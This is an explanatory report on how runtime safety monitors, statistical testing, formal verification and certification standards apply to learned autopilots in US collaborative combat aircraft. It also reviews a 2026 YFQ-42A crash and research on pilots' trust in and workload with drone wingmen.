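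The tests also revealed less obvious faults. When the pilot kept pushing against the floor, the jet bounced gently up and down as control passed back and forth. Guardrails also intervened well above the floor and restricted the pilot more than necessary. In some tests the jet lost speed rapidly, because Guardrails did not control airspeed and none of its limits covered angle of attack or pitch. This is dangerous in a fight, since a slow aircraft cannot turn hard or escape.

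These results are good evidence that the method works on a real fighter against a determined pilot. Fourteen test points are too few to establish a low failure rate, and an 18,700-foot floor left thousands of feet for recovery. More importantly, no learned agent was flying. The theorem applies equally to human and AI commands, but a learned agent might push against the limits for longer or in stranger ways than a test pilot would. *RTAEval* (2023) cites an earlier flight test in which a runtime monitor supervised a collision-avoidance neural network, but collision avoidance is a narrower task than flying a fighter in combat.

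A monitor can also affect how well a policy flies. If the policy was trained without the monitor, its commands will sometimes have effects that never occurred in training, which is another form of distribution shift. If it was trained with the monitor, it may never learn to stay away from the ground by itself. Hobbs and colleagues describe how best to include a monitor in training as an open research question.

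### Limits that nobody can write down

Every guarantee so far depends on the model being accurate. If the CCA that starts its pull at 428 metres is heavy with missiles and can manage a net acceleration of only 3 g, it needs 170 metres to stop descending and bottoms out at 258 metres, well below its floor. A monitor designed for the weakest pull the aircraft might manage would act at 470 metres. Engineers can extend the mathematics to cover a range of errors in this way, but the wider the range, the earlier the monitor has to interfere.

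Guardrails' model leaves out wind. A jet flying at 200 metres per second in a 60-degree bank takes about 18 seconds to turn from heading straight at a fence to flying along it. In that time, a wind of 30 metres per second could carry it about 550 metres closer to the fence than the model predicts. Spoofed satellite signals are just as bad, because the monitor will then enforce the fence in the wrong place.

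Auto GCAS does not act if a system it relies on fails, because a faulty navigation unit could otherwise make it roll the jet upside down and pull into the ground. This rule works because a pilot is still flying the jet. On a CCA, it would leave the learned policy unsupervised, perhaps just as the enemy began jamming. An uncrewed jet therefore needs another fallback, such as climbing to an altitude that is safe even with a poor estimate of its position.

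Better models and sensors would reduce all these problems, but they would not help when the aircraft has the wrong target. A safety function turns the aircraft's state into a number, which is easy to do for altitude, speed and distance from a geofence. Some weapons rules can also be expressed this way, such as a ban on firing while a known friendly aircraft is in the line of fire. But no formula can determine from the aircraft's state whether a contact is hostile, and a monitor that uses a wrongly identified track will approve the attack.

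Poor tactics are even harder to guard against, because a CCA could stay within every limit while flying into an ambush. Designers could add a rule that keeps it out of range of enemy missiles, but the aircraft could then do little fighting. Hobbs and colleagues describe designs with a monitor at each level, from stability up to task assignment. For the upper monitors, somebody still has to define an unsafe task precisely enough for software to recognise it.

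### What an intervention costs in combat

An unnecessary pull-up wastes a few seconds in peacetime training, but in combat it may spoil a shot, use up speed or turn the aircraft's hot exhaust towards an enemy missile. Simple backup manoeuvres are easy to verify, and pilots trust them because they are familiar, but simplicity and familiarity also make them easier for an enemy to predict. An opponent who knows that a collaborative combat aircraft always levels its wings and pulls up near a certain height could chase it down to that height and wait for the pull-up.

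If the monitor could choose between several manoeuvres, it could intervene later, waiting until only one would still work, but it would be less predictable. The Air Force's system for avoiding collisions between aircraft, Auto ACAS, considers nine. More manoeuvres also mean more to verify. Safety limits can conflict too. If a CCA is about to both hit the ground and cross a geofence, one experimental design deals with the more urgent danger first, so the aircraft may cross the fence. A system that considers both dangers together can find a better escape, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

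The safety margin may also be wrong for combat. Suppose an enemy has fired a missile at a CCA, which has a 50 percent chance of surviving if it stays above its altitude floor. Diving below the floor to hide behind a hill would raise its chance of escaping the missile to 70 percent, but with a 5 percent risk of hitting the ground. The dive is better because the aircraft would survive 0.70 × 0.95, or 66.5 percent, of the time. If there is no missile, the same dive only adds a 5 percent risk of a crash. With these numbers, diving is worthwhile if more than about 23 percent of missile warnings are real.

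A monitor could lower its floor whenever the aircraft's software reports a missile, but its guarantee would then depend on perception software that is much harder to verify, and an enemy could fake a missile to draw the aircraft down. The F-16 keeps its monitor simple by letting the pilot choose between the normal and minimum margins. But the pilot commanding a CCA would have to make that choice before the fight or send it over the data link, and a missile may leave only seconds to send it.

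## How much testing and proof can establish

A safety monitor's guarantee holds only if its model of the aircraft and its code are correct, so engineers have to check the monitor as well as the policy it supervises. For conventional software, they rely mainly on a disciplined development process. That process doesn't suit a trained network, so they depend more on testing and mathematical proof.

### Why requirement tracing fails for a network

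Civil authorities judge airborne software largely by how engineers developed it. Under DO-178C, the main standard, engineers write down everything the program must do and trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. For the requirement "below 300 metres, command a climb", an engineer can point to the line that compares the altitude with 300 and test it at 299 and 301. Tools also record which branches of the code the tests have run. If no test reaches a branch, either a test is missing or the program contains something nobody asked for.

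A trained network has no line of code for the altitude rule. If it has learned such a rule, thousands of weights produce it together, and no engineer chose any of them. Measuring code coverage doesn't help either, because a network's code consists mostly of loops that multiply and add, and every input runs all of them. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can therefore achieve 100 percent coverage. They also warn that a network may behave slightly differently on the aircraft's computer than on the one that trained it, as PHANG-MAN did on different graphics processors.

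### The standards in 2026

American military aircraft do not need a civil certificate. The Air Force certifies its own, using criteria from MIL-HDBK-516C, a Pentagon handbook from 2014. The software criteria are designed for conventional engineering, in which testers can check software against written requirements. They cover safe flight, so an aircraft could meet them all and still perform badly in combat. Because flight and mission software are separate, engineers can presumably apply the strictest criteria to the flight software alone.

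Civil bodies have done more to write rules for learned software. SAE International and EUROCAE, an American and a European standards organisation, are drafting a joint standard known as ARP6983 or ED-324. According to their committee slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. Reinforcement learning is left for a second edition. The first also omits information security and human factors, both of which matter for a CCA.

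The draft also excludes the most critical functions. Civil standards grade software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would not affect safety. The first edition leaves out levels A and B. The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE lists the standard as a draft due by 31 December.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has similar limits. At first, it will accept learned components only below levels A and B, and only if they were trained on labelled examples before use. Applicants must document their training data, test the network on separate data and estimate how much its performance could fall on new inputs. The American Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from individual projects. In one, it agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small network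 that suggests cruising altitudes to airline pilots, a level D function whose suggestions a pilot can ignore. Collins also supplies mission autonomy for CCAs, which is a far more demanding use.

Bezzecchi and his co-authors, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, want the two authorities to agree on one process, since companies would otherwise pay for certification twice. But a common process based on the current drafts would not cover a dogfighting policy. The FAA wants applicants to measure how closely a network's output matches the expected output in its data. That works for a network that imitates a known calculation of the best altitude, but a policy trained by reinforcement learning has a simulator and a reward function instead of a list of correct manoeuvres to match.

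### What a clean record proves

Testers who cannot trace a network's reasoning can still count its failures. Suppose it fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. It will succeed n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would occur only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

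The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For the 14 successful test points of the Guardrails flights, the exact upper bound on the failure rate is 19 percent. A method that failed one time in six would still have an 8 percent chance of passing all 14.

Tactical reliability takes fairly few trials to demonstrate by this standard. Showing that an aircraft completes a task at least 95 percent of the time takes 59 trials without a failure, and 99 percent takes 299. Showing that accidents are rare is much harder. The same reasoning gives the failure-free flight hours needed to show that accidents occur below a chosen rate. The table uses approximate civil targets for failures of airliner systems and assumes ten test aircraft that each fly 300 hours a year.

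| Level | Worst effect | Target per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for ten aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 year |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 100 years |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 10,000 years |
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1 million years |

Testing software for a million years is impractical, so civil authorities rely on how engineers developed it. Losing requirement tracing is serious because testing cannot replace it at the higher levels.

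An air force can accept more accidents than an airline, especially with no crew aboard. The F-16 has had roughly three serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours over its life. Showing that a CCA is at least as safe would take about 100,000 hours without a serious accident, or 33 years for the ten aircraft. A single accident would raise that to about 158,000 hours. A fleet of 150 could fly 100,000 hours in just over two years, but by then the Air Force would already have bought the aircraft.

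Javorsek (2022), then an Air Force colonel in charge of F-35 operational testing, made the same comparison with cars in *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith*. He cited an estimate that it takes 275 million miles of driving to show that a self-driving car is as trustworthy as a human driver. The same formula gives this figure when the death rate for human drivers is about 1.09 per 100 million miles. Javorsek noted that car makers had hundreds of vehicles on public roads, while the Air Force had one or two aircraft for testing autonomy. He proposed fitting whole squadrons of crewed aircraft with autonomy so that pilots could supervise it during ordinary flying and testers could record the hours between interventions.

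The VENOM kit does this for a small group of F-16s. It is a good way to collect hours, but the intervention rate can make the software look better than it is, because easy flights produce few interventions and some pilots wait longer than others before taking over. Even 5,000 hours without an intervention would show only that the rate was below about one in 1,700 hours.

The conditions of the trials matter as much as their number. Suppose an air force flies 300 successful sorties, only six of them under jamming. The upper bound on the failure rate is 1 percent overall, but 39 percent for jammed sorties alone. If half the wartime sorties faced jamming, the test record would be consistent with a wartime failure rate near 20 percent. The bound also assumes independent trials, but twenty flights against the same target on the same clear morning may all succeed for the same reason.

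### Getting more from simulation

A single desktop program running at the speed of BVR Sim could simulate 300,000 hours of one-against-one combat in about four months. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says that testing every combat scenario live is not feasible, and that testers must keep checking simulators against physical tests.

Those checks limit what simulated hours can prove, because a simulator can reveal only failures whose causes it models. Suppose 500 real flights have produced no failures of the kind the simulator would miss. The rate of such failures could still be as high as 3/500, or 0.6 percent per flight, and another million simulated hours would not lower that figure.

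Even in simulation, testers can waste most of their time on uneventful flights. Importance sampling makes the dangerous conditions more common and then corrects for having done so. If P(x) is the real probability of conditions x and Q(x) is their probability in the test, the estimated failure rate is

(1/n) · Σ P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ), summed over the runs that fail

Suppose a sensor fault coincides with a strong gust on one flight in 10,000, and the aircraft crashes in one in ten of those flights and in no others. The true crash rate is one in 100,000. Ordinary simulation would need about five million runs to produce 50 crashes. If testers instead include the fault and gust in half of their runs, they can expect 50 crashes in 1,000 runs. Each crash then counts as (1/10,000)/(1/2), or 1/5,000 of a crash, so the estimate is again one in 100,000.

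The correction works only if the dangerous condition occurs on one flight in 10,000, as assumed. Meteorologists can measure how often gusts occur, but the enemy chooses how often to jam, and an enemy who could cause the dangerous condition on one flight in ten would raise the crash rate a thousandfold. The method also misses any kind of failure that its designers never sampled. Results for combat should therefore give the failure rate under each condition separately, without assuming how often each condition occurs.

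Testers who don't know which conditions are dangerous can search for them. In adaptive stress testing, a second learning program chooses the gusts, sensor errors and opponent's moves, and receives a reward when the policy fails. The reward is larger when the events leading to the failure are more likely, so the search favors plausible failures over ones such as a crash in a hurricane. Engineers can use the results to decide what to fix and where to concentrate importance sampling. A search that finds no failures doesn't put an upper bound on the failure rate, because a better search might find some, as new attacks did against the defended versions of KataGo.

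Careful choice of test points also reduces the number of real flights needed. Ten conditions that can each be on or off, such as jamming or cloud, have 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen flights can cover all four settings of every pair. These flights may miss a fault that depends on three conditions at once. Flight testers also normally assume that an aircraft behaves smoothly between test points, so good results at 300 and 400 knots imply a good result at 350. Javorsek argues that even the F-35 is too complex for this approach to work reliably. The approach is even less reliable for a learned policy, because a small change in inputs can make the policy switch to another manoeuvre.

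### Proving a property

Formal verification can cover every input in a region, including those between test points. The standard example is ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its table of recommended turns took up about two gigabytes, so its designers trained 45 small neural networks to approximate the table. Each network receives the distance, direction and relative heading of the other aircraft, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five instructions: "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed, and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system follows the instruction with the lowest score.

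In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues presented a solver that could prove properties of these networks. One property is that a network should never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead and approaching at high speed. The solver looks for a counterexample, meaning any combination of distance, direction, heading and the two aircraft's speeds within those limits for which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. It can find one, prove that none exists, or run out of time. For this property, it proved in about eight hours that none existed in any of the 42 networks checked.

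Another property stated that if the other aircraft was at a very different altitude and the previous instruction was a weak left turn, the network should either repeat that instruction or output "clear of conflict". The solver found an input for which the network did neither, and which random testing might never have found.

These networks consist of units that output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of their inputs. Each unit is therefore either off, with an output of zero, or on, with an output of z. A tiny network shows how a solver uses this:

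y = max(0, 2x − 1) + max(0, 1 − 2x), for x from 0 to 1

Suppose the solver has to prove that y never exceeds 1. Each unit can reach 1, so adding their separate limits gives only y ≤ 2, which is too weak to prove the claim. The solver then splits the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0.5, the second unit is off and y = 2x − 1, which is at most 1. If x is below 0.5, the first unit is off and y = 1 − 2x, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every x, so y never exceeds 1.

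An ACAS Xu network has 300 units that can each be on or off, so there are in principle 2³⁰⁰ cases to check, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Solvers avoid most of them by calculating which units stay on or stay off throughout the input region being checked. Katz and colleagues proved that the general verification problem is NP-complete, so in the worst case the work probably grows exponentially with the size of the network.

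Practical progress has still been fast. By 2025 the best verification tools solved most ACAS Xu problems in seconds and handled image networks with millions of weights, while one ACAS Xu network has about 13,000. The benchmarks for VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, have included an image network with about 138 million weights. For networks that large, the tools usually prove only that tiny changes to one image, sometimes to just a few of its pixels, don't change the network's answer. Proving a property across a wide range of flight conditions is much harder, even for a smaller network.

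A proof is also only as useful as the property it proves. In the head-on example, the two aircraft close at more than 1,900 feet per second, so they are less than a second apart. The network will call for a turn, but by then a turn could hardly help. The property also doesn't specify which way to turn.

Each of these proofs covers a single decision. PHANG-MAN made 50 decisions a second, or up to 15,000 in a five-minute fight, and each one changed the situation for the next. Some tools follow a network and an aircraft together over time, but the range of possible positions they have to track widens at every step. Formal verification is therefore better suited to a monitor, whose rules are short and explicit, than to a whole dogfighting policy, where nobody has written down what property the tactics should be proved to have.

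### What retraining does to the evidence

Retraining can change every weight in a network, so a thousand successful flights with the old version are only indirect evidence about the new one. Changes to the hardware or software running the network can matter too. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that under EASA's guidance, a company making such changes has to work out which parts of the assessment to repeat.

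The Air Force's plan to update mission software often therefore limits how much flight testing can establish about each version. Suppose 150 CCAs each fly 25 hours a month and receive new software every month. Each version would collect 3,750 flight hours, so even with no failures, the data would show only that failures are rarer than about one in 1,250 hours. Reaching one in 100,000 would mean leaving the software unchanged for 80 months while the enemy's tactics changed.

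The simplest way to limit retesting is to limit what a change can affect, for example by separating flight software from mission software. Building a policy from separate parts, such as PHANG-MAN's specialists, similarly reduces retesting, though engineers who replace one specialist still have to test how the selector uses it.

Developers can also run the old and new versions of the software through the same stored scenarios. Suppose the old version passes 9,500 out of 10,000 and the new one passes 9,600. The new version has a higher pass rate, but it may have passed 180 scenarios that the old one failed and failed 80 that the old one passed. Engineers can inspect those 80 before release. Such regression tests take little effort to repeat, as do many formal proofs. But developers may gradually fit the software to the stored scenarios, so some scenarios should stay secret from them.

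Before a new version of the autonomy software takes control, it can run in the background on the aircraft while the old version flies, and engineers can compare the two versions' commands. This exposes the new version to real sensor data at little risk. But the new version is tested only in situations that the old version's decisions have produced, so the comparison can't show what would have happened if the new version had been flying.

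### The crash of 6 April 2026

The first publicly reported crash of an American CCA involved conventional software. A YFQ-42A crashed on 6 April after take-off from a company airport in the California desert, according to General Atomics' *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026). Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. The company paused flights and investigated the crash jointly with the Air Force.

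General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". Engineers changed the software, technical authorities approved the change, and flights resumed on 20 May, the day before the company's announcement, as Defense One (2026) reported. The autopilot is part of flight autonomy and separate from the mission software, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*. No public account describes the autopilot as machine-learned.

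The company has not said how large the error was or how it led to the crash, but such an error is dangerous. Lift grows with the square of speed, so an aircraft 10 percent heavier than its autopilot is set for needs about 5 percent more speed to fly with its wings at the same angle to the air. The centre of gravity affects how strongly the aircraft responds to its controls. In a stable aircraft, it lies ahead of the point where extra lift acts when the nose rises. If the autopilot is set for a gap of 20 centimetres between the two and the real gap is 10, the same elevator movement changes the wings' angle to the air about twice as much as expected, and the autopilot may overcorrect. A CCA's weight and balance also change in flight as it burns fuel and releases missiles.

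Requirement tracing is designed for software like this. An engineer could trace the requirement "calculate the centre of gravity" to a few lines of code and compare the result with a weighed aircraft. But tracing is good at catching only faults in the code, and it is unclear whether this fault lay in the code, the requirement or the input data. A runtime monitor that used the same wrong weight and balance figures might also have missed it.

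The president of General Atomics' aircraft division told Aviation Week that the fault behind the YFQ-42 crash came from a new, high-performance autopilot designed for the CCA (*General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*). That makes the crash less surprising, but it also weakens any assumption that the flight software is the proven part of the aircraft.

Col. Timothy Helfrich, the Air Force's head of fighter purchases, said the response to the crash supported the decision to "accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk", according to Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*. He is right that a test flight over a desert, with no one aboard, is a good place to discover such a fault. His remark that the team had "pushed the envelope" is less convincing, because the crash came soon after take-off and involved two of the most basic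 quantities in flight. The return to flight shows that the authorities accepted the repair, but the repaired autopilot was new software with too short a record to establish a low failure rate.

### What auditors have found

Both companies won production contracts ten weeks after the crash, as Novelly (2026) reported in *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*. Emerald Flag, the CCAs' first large exercise with crewed aircraft, was not due until September, according to Trevithick (2026) in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*. Public audits contain little information about whether the testing before those contracts was sufficient.

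The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the Pentagon for Congress, concluded in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) that the rules for such testing fall short of good commercial practice, especially for the largest programmes. They often do not require programmes to involve testers early, test in repeated cycles or collect users' opinions throughout. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

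The CCA programme seems to do better than the rules on some of these points. In April, airmen from an operational unit flew the YFQ-44A without relying on engineers or test pilots. MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise* describes a later exercise at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada that tried out a faster process for operational testing. Early use by ordinary crews is good for finding awkward procedures and unreliable equipment, but less suited to finding rare failures, because that takes many more hours of use than a few exercises provide.

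The order of decisions is harder to defend. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) recommends that programmes meant to deliver quickly start with mature technologies or develop immature ones separately. It found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered the Pentagon's fast-track process between 2018 and 2025 had started with immature technologies. The assessment covers 12 Air Force programmes individually, but the CCA is not among them. By GAO's standard, holding a separate competition for the mission software is sensible, but ordering airframes a year before choosing that software is risky because the software may not be mature.

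Independent oversight has also become weaker. GAO reports that the defence secretary ordered DOT&E in May 2025 to cut its civilian staff and drop functions not required by law. In November 2025 he told the department to reduce test oversight generally. These changes leave fewer people outside the programme to question a test plan, though faster approval may well bring useful aircraft into service sooner.

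Air Force Materiel Command, which develops and buys the service's equipment, lists nine CCA milestones from April 2024 to August 2026, including first flights, the software demonstrations and the July missile launch. The list gives no flight hours, numbers of attempts or failure counts. Without those figures, outsiders cannot calculate even the 3/n bound for the aircraft the Air Force is buying.

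## How pilots command autonomous aircraft and calibrate their trust

A pilot commanding a CCA has to decide when to rely on it and when to step in, often within seconds and while flying a fighter. How closely the pilot needs to monitor the CCA depends largely on the kind of order they have given it.

### From steering to general orders

| Level of command | Example | What the software decides |
|---|---|---|
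| Steering | Moving a stick and throttle by remote control | How to keep the aircraft stable |
| Flight path | "Fly west at 6,000 metres" | How to move the controls |
| Behaviour | "Fly formation off me" | Path, speed and spacing |
| Task | "Intercept track 12" | Route, use of sensors, firing position |
| General order | "Keep enemy fighters away from the tanker" | Which tasks to do, and in what order |

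Maj. Gen. Scott Jobe of Air Combat Command gives the example of ordering a drone to fly in formation. In The War Zone's *Autonomy With Limits Essential For Future Drones Air Force Generals Say*, he lists formation flying, along with automatic take-off, landing and route planning, as things drones could already do fairly well. More general orders save the pilot work but make the aircraft's next action harder to predict. Aerospace America describes a plan to let pilots turn a drone's autonomy up or down, depending on how much the mission commander trusts it.

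Turning down the autonomy is also the usual way to correct a mistake. In War on the Rocks' *A Rulebook for Surprises*, a test pilot describes the first live flight of the autonomy software on one of these aircraft. The software had to hold an altitude and speed and decide which way to turn to stay inside a set area. It made an inappropriate turn, so the pilot ordered it onto a heading chosen before the flight, to reduce the risk of a mid-air collision. The test team also had an expert on call, which a pilot in combat would not have.

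The test pilot mainly argues that a surprising action may be a good one. For example, if one corner of a patrol area closes, an agent may cover more ground by cutting across the area instead of following the new boundary. Pilots have learned to treat unexpected behaviour as a malfunction, but if they override all of it, they lose much of what a learned policy could add. Accepting all of it could lead to a collision. Air Combat Command has drafted three volumes of CCA operating manuals, but according to the test pilot, no guidance yet teaches operators to judge whether a surprising agent is "smart or broken".

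The proposed remedy is a manual that rates each task by how hard it is for the agent, gives the risk as a probability, and accounts for how much attention the operator can spare. This is sensible, but the probabilities would have to come from test records, and engineers would need to recheck them after each software update.

### How researchers measure trust

The easiest way to measure pilots' trust in an autonomous system is to ask them. A widely used questionnaire by Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000) has people rate 12 statements, such as "I am confident in the system", from 1 to 7. The answers show attitudes, which may differ from what people do in the air. Pilots' comments have the same weakness. Javorsek reports that pilots unanimously praised Death Claw, a program that held the gun's aim during the last part of a ground attack and flew in 2017 on the aircraft now called the X-62A. The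 praise shows that pilots found the program useful, but not whether they would have noticed if the program had aimed at the wrong spot.

Eye tracking shows where a pilot looks and for how long. Frequent glances at a CCA's symbol may mean that the pilot distrusts it, that the symbol is hard to read, or that the CCA is doing something interesting. Heart rate, sweating and pupil size are even harder to interpret. Heart rate rises in a hard turn whether or not the pilot trusts the software, and pupils respond to light. Researchers therefore need to compare each pilot's readings with readings from the same pilot in similar flying without the CCA.

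Behaviour is the closest measure of how much a pilot relies on an autonomous aircraft. Researchers can count how often the pilot checks the aircraft, overrides it or refuses its requests. But ten overrides in an hour could mean that the pilot distrusts the software or that the software performed badly, so the count is hard to interpret unless researchers also know when the software was right.

### When high trust is a failure

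In the invented example below, a CCA makes 100 requests to fire. It has correctly identified an enemy in 80 of them and picked the wrong aircraft in the other 20. The last column adds 1 for each correct shot refused and 10 for each wrong shot approved.

| Pilot | Right requests approved (of 80) | Wrong requests approved (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) | Gap between approval rates | Cost of errors |
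|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 78 | 18 | 80 | 7.5 points | 182 |
| Wary | 40 | 2 | 58 | 40 points | 60 |
| Indiscriminate | 64 | 16 | 68 | 0 points | 176 |
| Discerning | 72 | 4 | 88 | 70 points | 48 |

The trusting pilot would probably score highest on a questionnaire. This pilot makes far more correct decisions than the wary one, but also approves 18 attacks on the wrong aircraft. The wary pilot does better overall if one wrong attack is worse than about 2.4 missed chances, as it surely is when the aircraft attacked is friendly.

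A test of calibrated trust should measure the gap between how often a pilot approves right requests and how often the pilot approves wrong ones, as well as the average approval rate. For example, a pilot might approve 80 percent of requests from a system that is right 80 percent of the time, but approve wrong requests as readily as right ones. On average, this reliance would match the system's trustworthiness exactly, but it would be useless because the pilot would not be distinguishing right requests from wrong ones.

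Researchers need to observe enough errors to measure the gap. If the software errs once in 100 requests, a short trial may contain no errors, so researchers have to plant some in a simulator. They also have to keep errors fairly rare, because pilots who expect constant mistakes will be more alert than on an ordinary mission.

### The trust experiments in Air Combat Evolution

The underlying goal of DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, famous for its dogfights, was to learn what leads human pilots to trust an AI wingman, according to Aerospace America. For the first experiments, which DARPA described in March 2021, a University of Iowa laboratory fitted an L-29, a two-seat jet trainer, with sensors that recorded a pilot's physical responses. A safety pilot in the front seat moved the controls as the AI instructed. The researchers studied the pilot in the back seat, to whom the AI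 appeared to be flying the jet. This let them study trust before the software had clearance to control a jet.

The pilot in the back had a battle-management task in the meantime. Javorsek, who ran ACE in its early years, shows the same design in his 2022 slides. The pilot works as a mission commander during a "semi-automated dogfight" while a tracker in the helmet follows the pilot's eyes. Checking the dogfight leaves less time for the commander's task. If a pilot spent 60 percent of the time on that task in the first fight and 85 percent in the tenth, the pilot would have come to rely more on the software.

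The design is good because it measures reliance during the flight without interrupting the pilot with questions. But it cannot by itself distinguish calibrated trust from complacency. Telling them apart would require the software to make some mistakes, so that researchers could check whether the pilot's eyes went back to the dogfight afterwards. Hand-flying may also have hidden part of the problem, since a human pilot would tend to smooth out jerky commands.

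Neither DARPA's announcement nor the slides give the number of pilots or any results, so ACE's public contribution is a method. In *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force*, the transcript of a 2026 Air & Space Forces Association panel, a speaker expects the X-62A and perhaps the VENOM F-16s to help answer the same question, with a human on board to supervise.

### How many aircraft one pilot can supervise

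Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, who study human control of robots, proposed a simple estimate in the early 2000s. If a machine needs a person's attention for a time A and can then be left alone for a time L, one person can look after at most (L + A)/A of them. A fighter pilot also has to fly and fight, so the result needs multiplying by the share of time the pilot can spare, f:

N = f · (L + A) / A

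If A is 10 seconds and f is 40 percent, both invented values, the number depends heavily on how long the CCA can be left alone.

| Time a CCA can be left alone | CCAs one pilot can supervise |
|---|---|
| 90 seconds | 4 |
| 40 seconds | 2 |
| 10 seconds | 0.8 |

A CCA that needs checking every few seconds therefore takes more attention than the pilot has, even if it is the only one. The average also doesn't account for several CCAs needing help at once. In the earlier example, the chance to fire lasted 25 seconds, and the pilot needed 10 seconds to examine a target and decide. If two CCAs need a decision at the same moment, the second gets it after 20 seconds, which leaves 5 seconds for the messages. If three do, the third gets its decision after 30 seconds, which is too late.

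Browne and colleagues object to tethering mainly because they think crews will have to devote scarce attention to supervising machines that range from "marginally functional to completely unpredictable". They also distrust simulator studies that found benefits, because the simulated wingmen had perfect knowledge of their simulated world and behaved better than real ones would. They give no workload measurements of their own.

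Fighter pilots already had a heavy workload before CCAs. Roza, in *What it might be like for Air Force fighter pilots to command*, cites a historian's count of 20 pieces of information on the F-16's head-up display and about 16 choices on the control stick, and asks how a pilot could also manage half a dozen drones. The US Army has a similar problem in helicopters, where multiple tablets and data feeds are overloading crews, according to Maj. Gen. Cain Baker in Defense Daily's *U.S. Army Aviation Center of Excellence Wants Recon Drones With Multiple Sensors*. He wants drones that, like the crews of scout helicopters in the past, share information among themselves and manoeuvre around threats without consulting the cockpit on every report.

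Older research supports the officers' general point. Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined 20 studies of automated aids that warn people of faults or dangers, and found that aids with a reliability below about 70 percent left people worse off than having no aid. The threshold may be different for a wingman, which does more than give warnings, but an unreliable one could also do more harm than good.

Cantwell (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Air Force’s Robot Wingmen*, reports that pilots in the unit that experiments with CCAs at first wanted as much information and detailed control as possible. After repeated practice, much of it in virtual environments, they asked for less, which reduced their workload. If this is typical, the first flights with CCAs will make the workload look heavier than it would be for an experienced crew.

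But this is a general impression from officials who want the programme to succeed, and pilots who ask for less information may be well calibrated or complacent. In an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), people flew a simple simulator and managed its fuel while automation monitored the engines. They caught only about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant, compared with about four-fifths when it varied. The problem largely disappeared when monitoring the engines was their only task, but fighter pilots always have other tasks.

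Browne and his co-authors are right that an unreliable wingman takes up a pilot's attention, but it is not yet known whether the CCAs of 2026 are that unreliable. The Air Force could answer this by publishing the pilots' workload and the share of planted errors they caught, with and without the CCAs.

### Flights with crewed fighters

In a flight test at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, an F-15E and an F-16 flew with two XQ-58 drones in a two-against-two fight beyond visual range, according to Aerospace America. The main aim was to study the workload and awareness of a pilot managing drones as well as a jet. Airforce Technology's *USAF F-16, F-15 pilots in human-machine teaming demo* describes what is probably the same event, but says that each pilot controlled two drones. The test produced recommendations for cockpit displays, including how to show the autonomy's planned actions. Neither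 account gives workload figures to support the claim that such drones may reduce workload.

On the F-22's first flight commanding a CCA, in October 2026, the pilot gave broad tactical instructions to a single YFQ-44A, whose software worked out how to carry them out (ExecutiveGov, 2026). The aircraft performed manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks, according to *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026). Test pilots, operational testers, software engineers and the Experimental Operations Unit took part, and the Air Force plans to use the data for further software integration and testing.

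The flight shows that the aircraft can act on high-level orders from a fighter's cockpit. It gives much less evidence about trust, because the Air Force has not said which orders the pilot gave, how often the pilot had to correct the aircraft, or what else the pilot was doing. The flight also involved only one CCA, so it could not test how a pilot divides attention among several.

The next step was Emerald Flag, an exercise that Eglin's test wing has led since 2020. Two YFQ-42As and two YFQ-44As flew about 1,785 miles from Nevada to Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida to take part, Trevithick and Altman reported on 3 December in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (2026). Emerald Flag is the first large exercise for the Air Force's own CCAs, but Boeing's MQ-28 had already flown with American and allied aircraft at Valiant Shield in June (AVweb, *Boeing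 MQ-28 Flies With U.S. Air Force In Indo-Pacific Exercise*, 2026).

Lt. Col. Lyndon Bartlett, the Experimental Operations Unit's director of operations, said in September that the CCAs would join older and newer fighters in an attack on an enemy's air power. The attack would also be the first live demonstration of a complete chain of combat tasks with CCAs. He expected the demonstration to be small, but thought crews would gain "trust in the CCA" through such steps, and that this trust would be as valuable as learning whether the radio and the "target" button worked.

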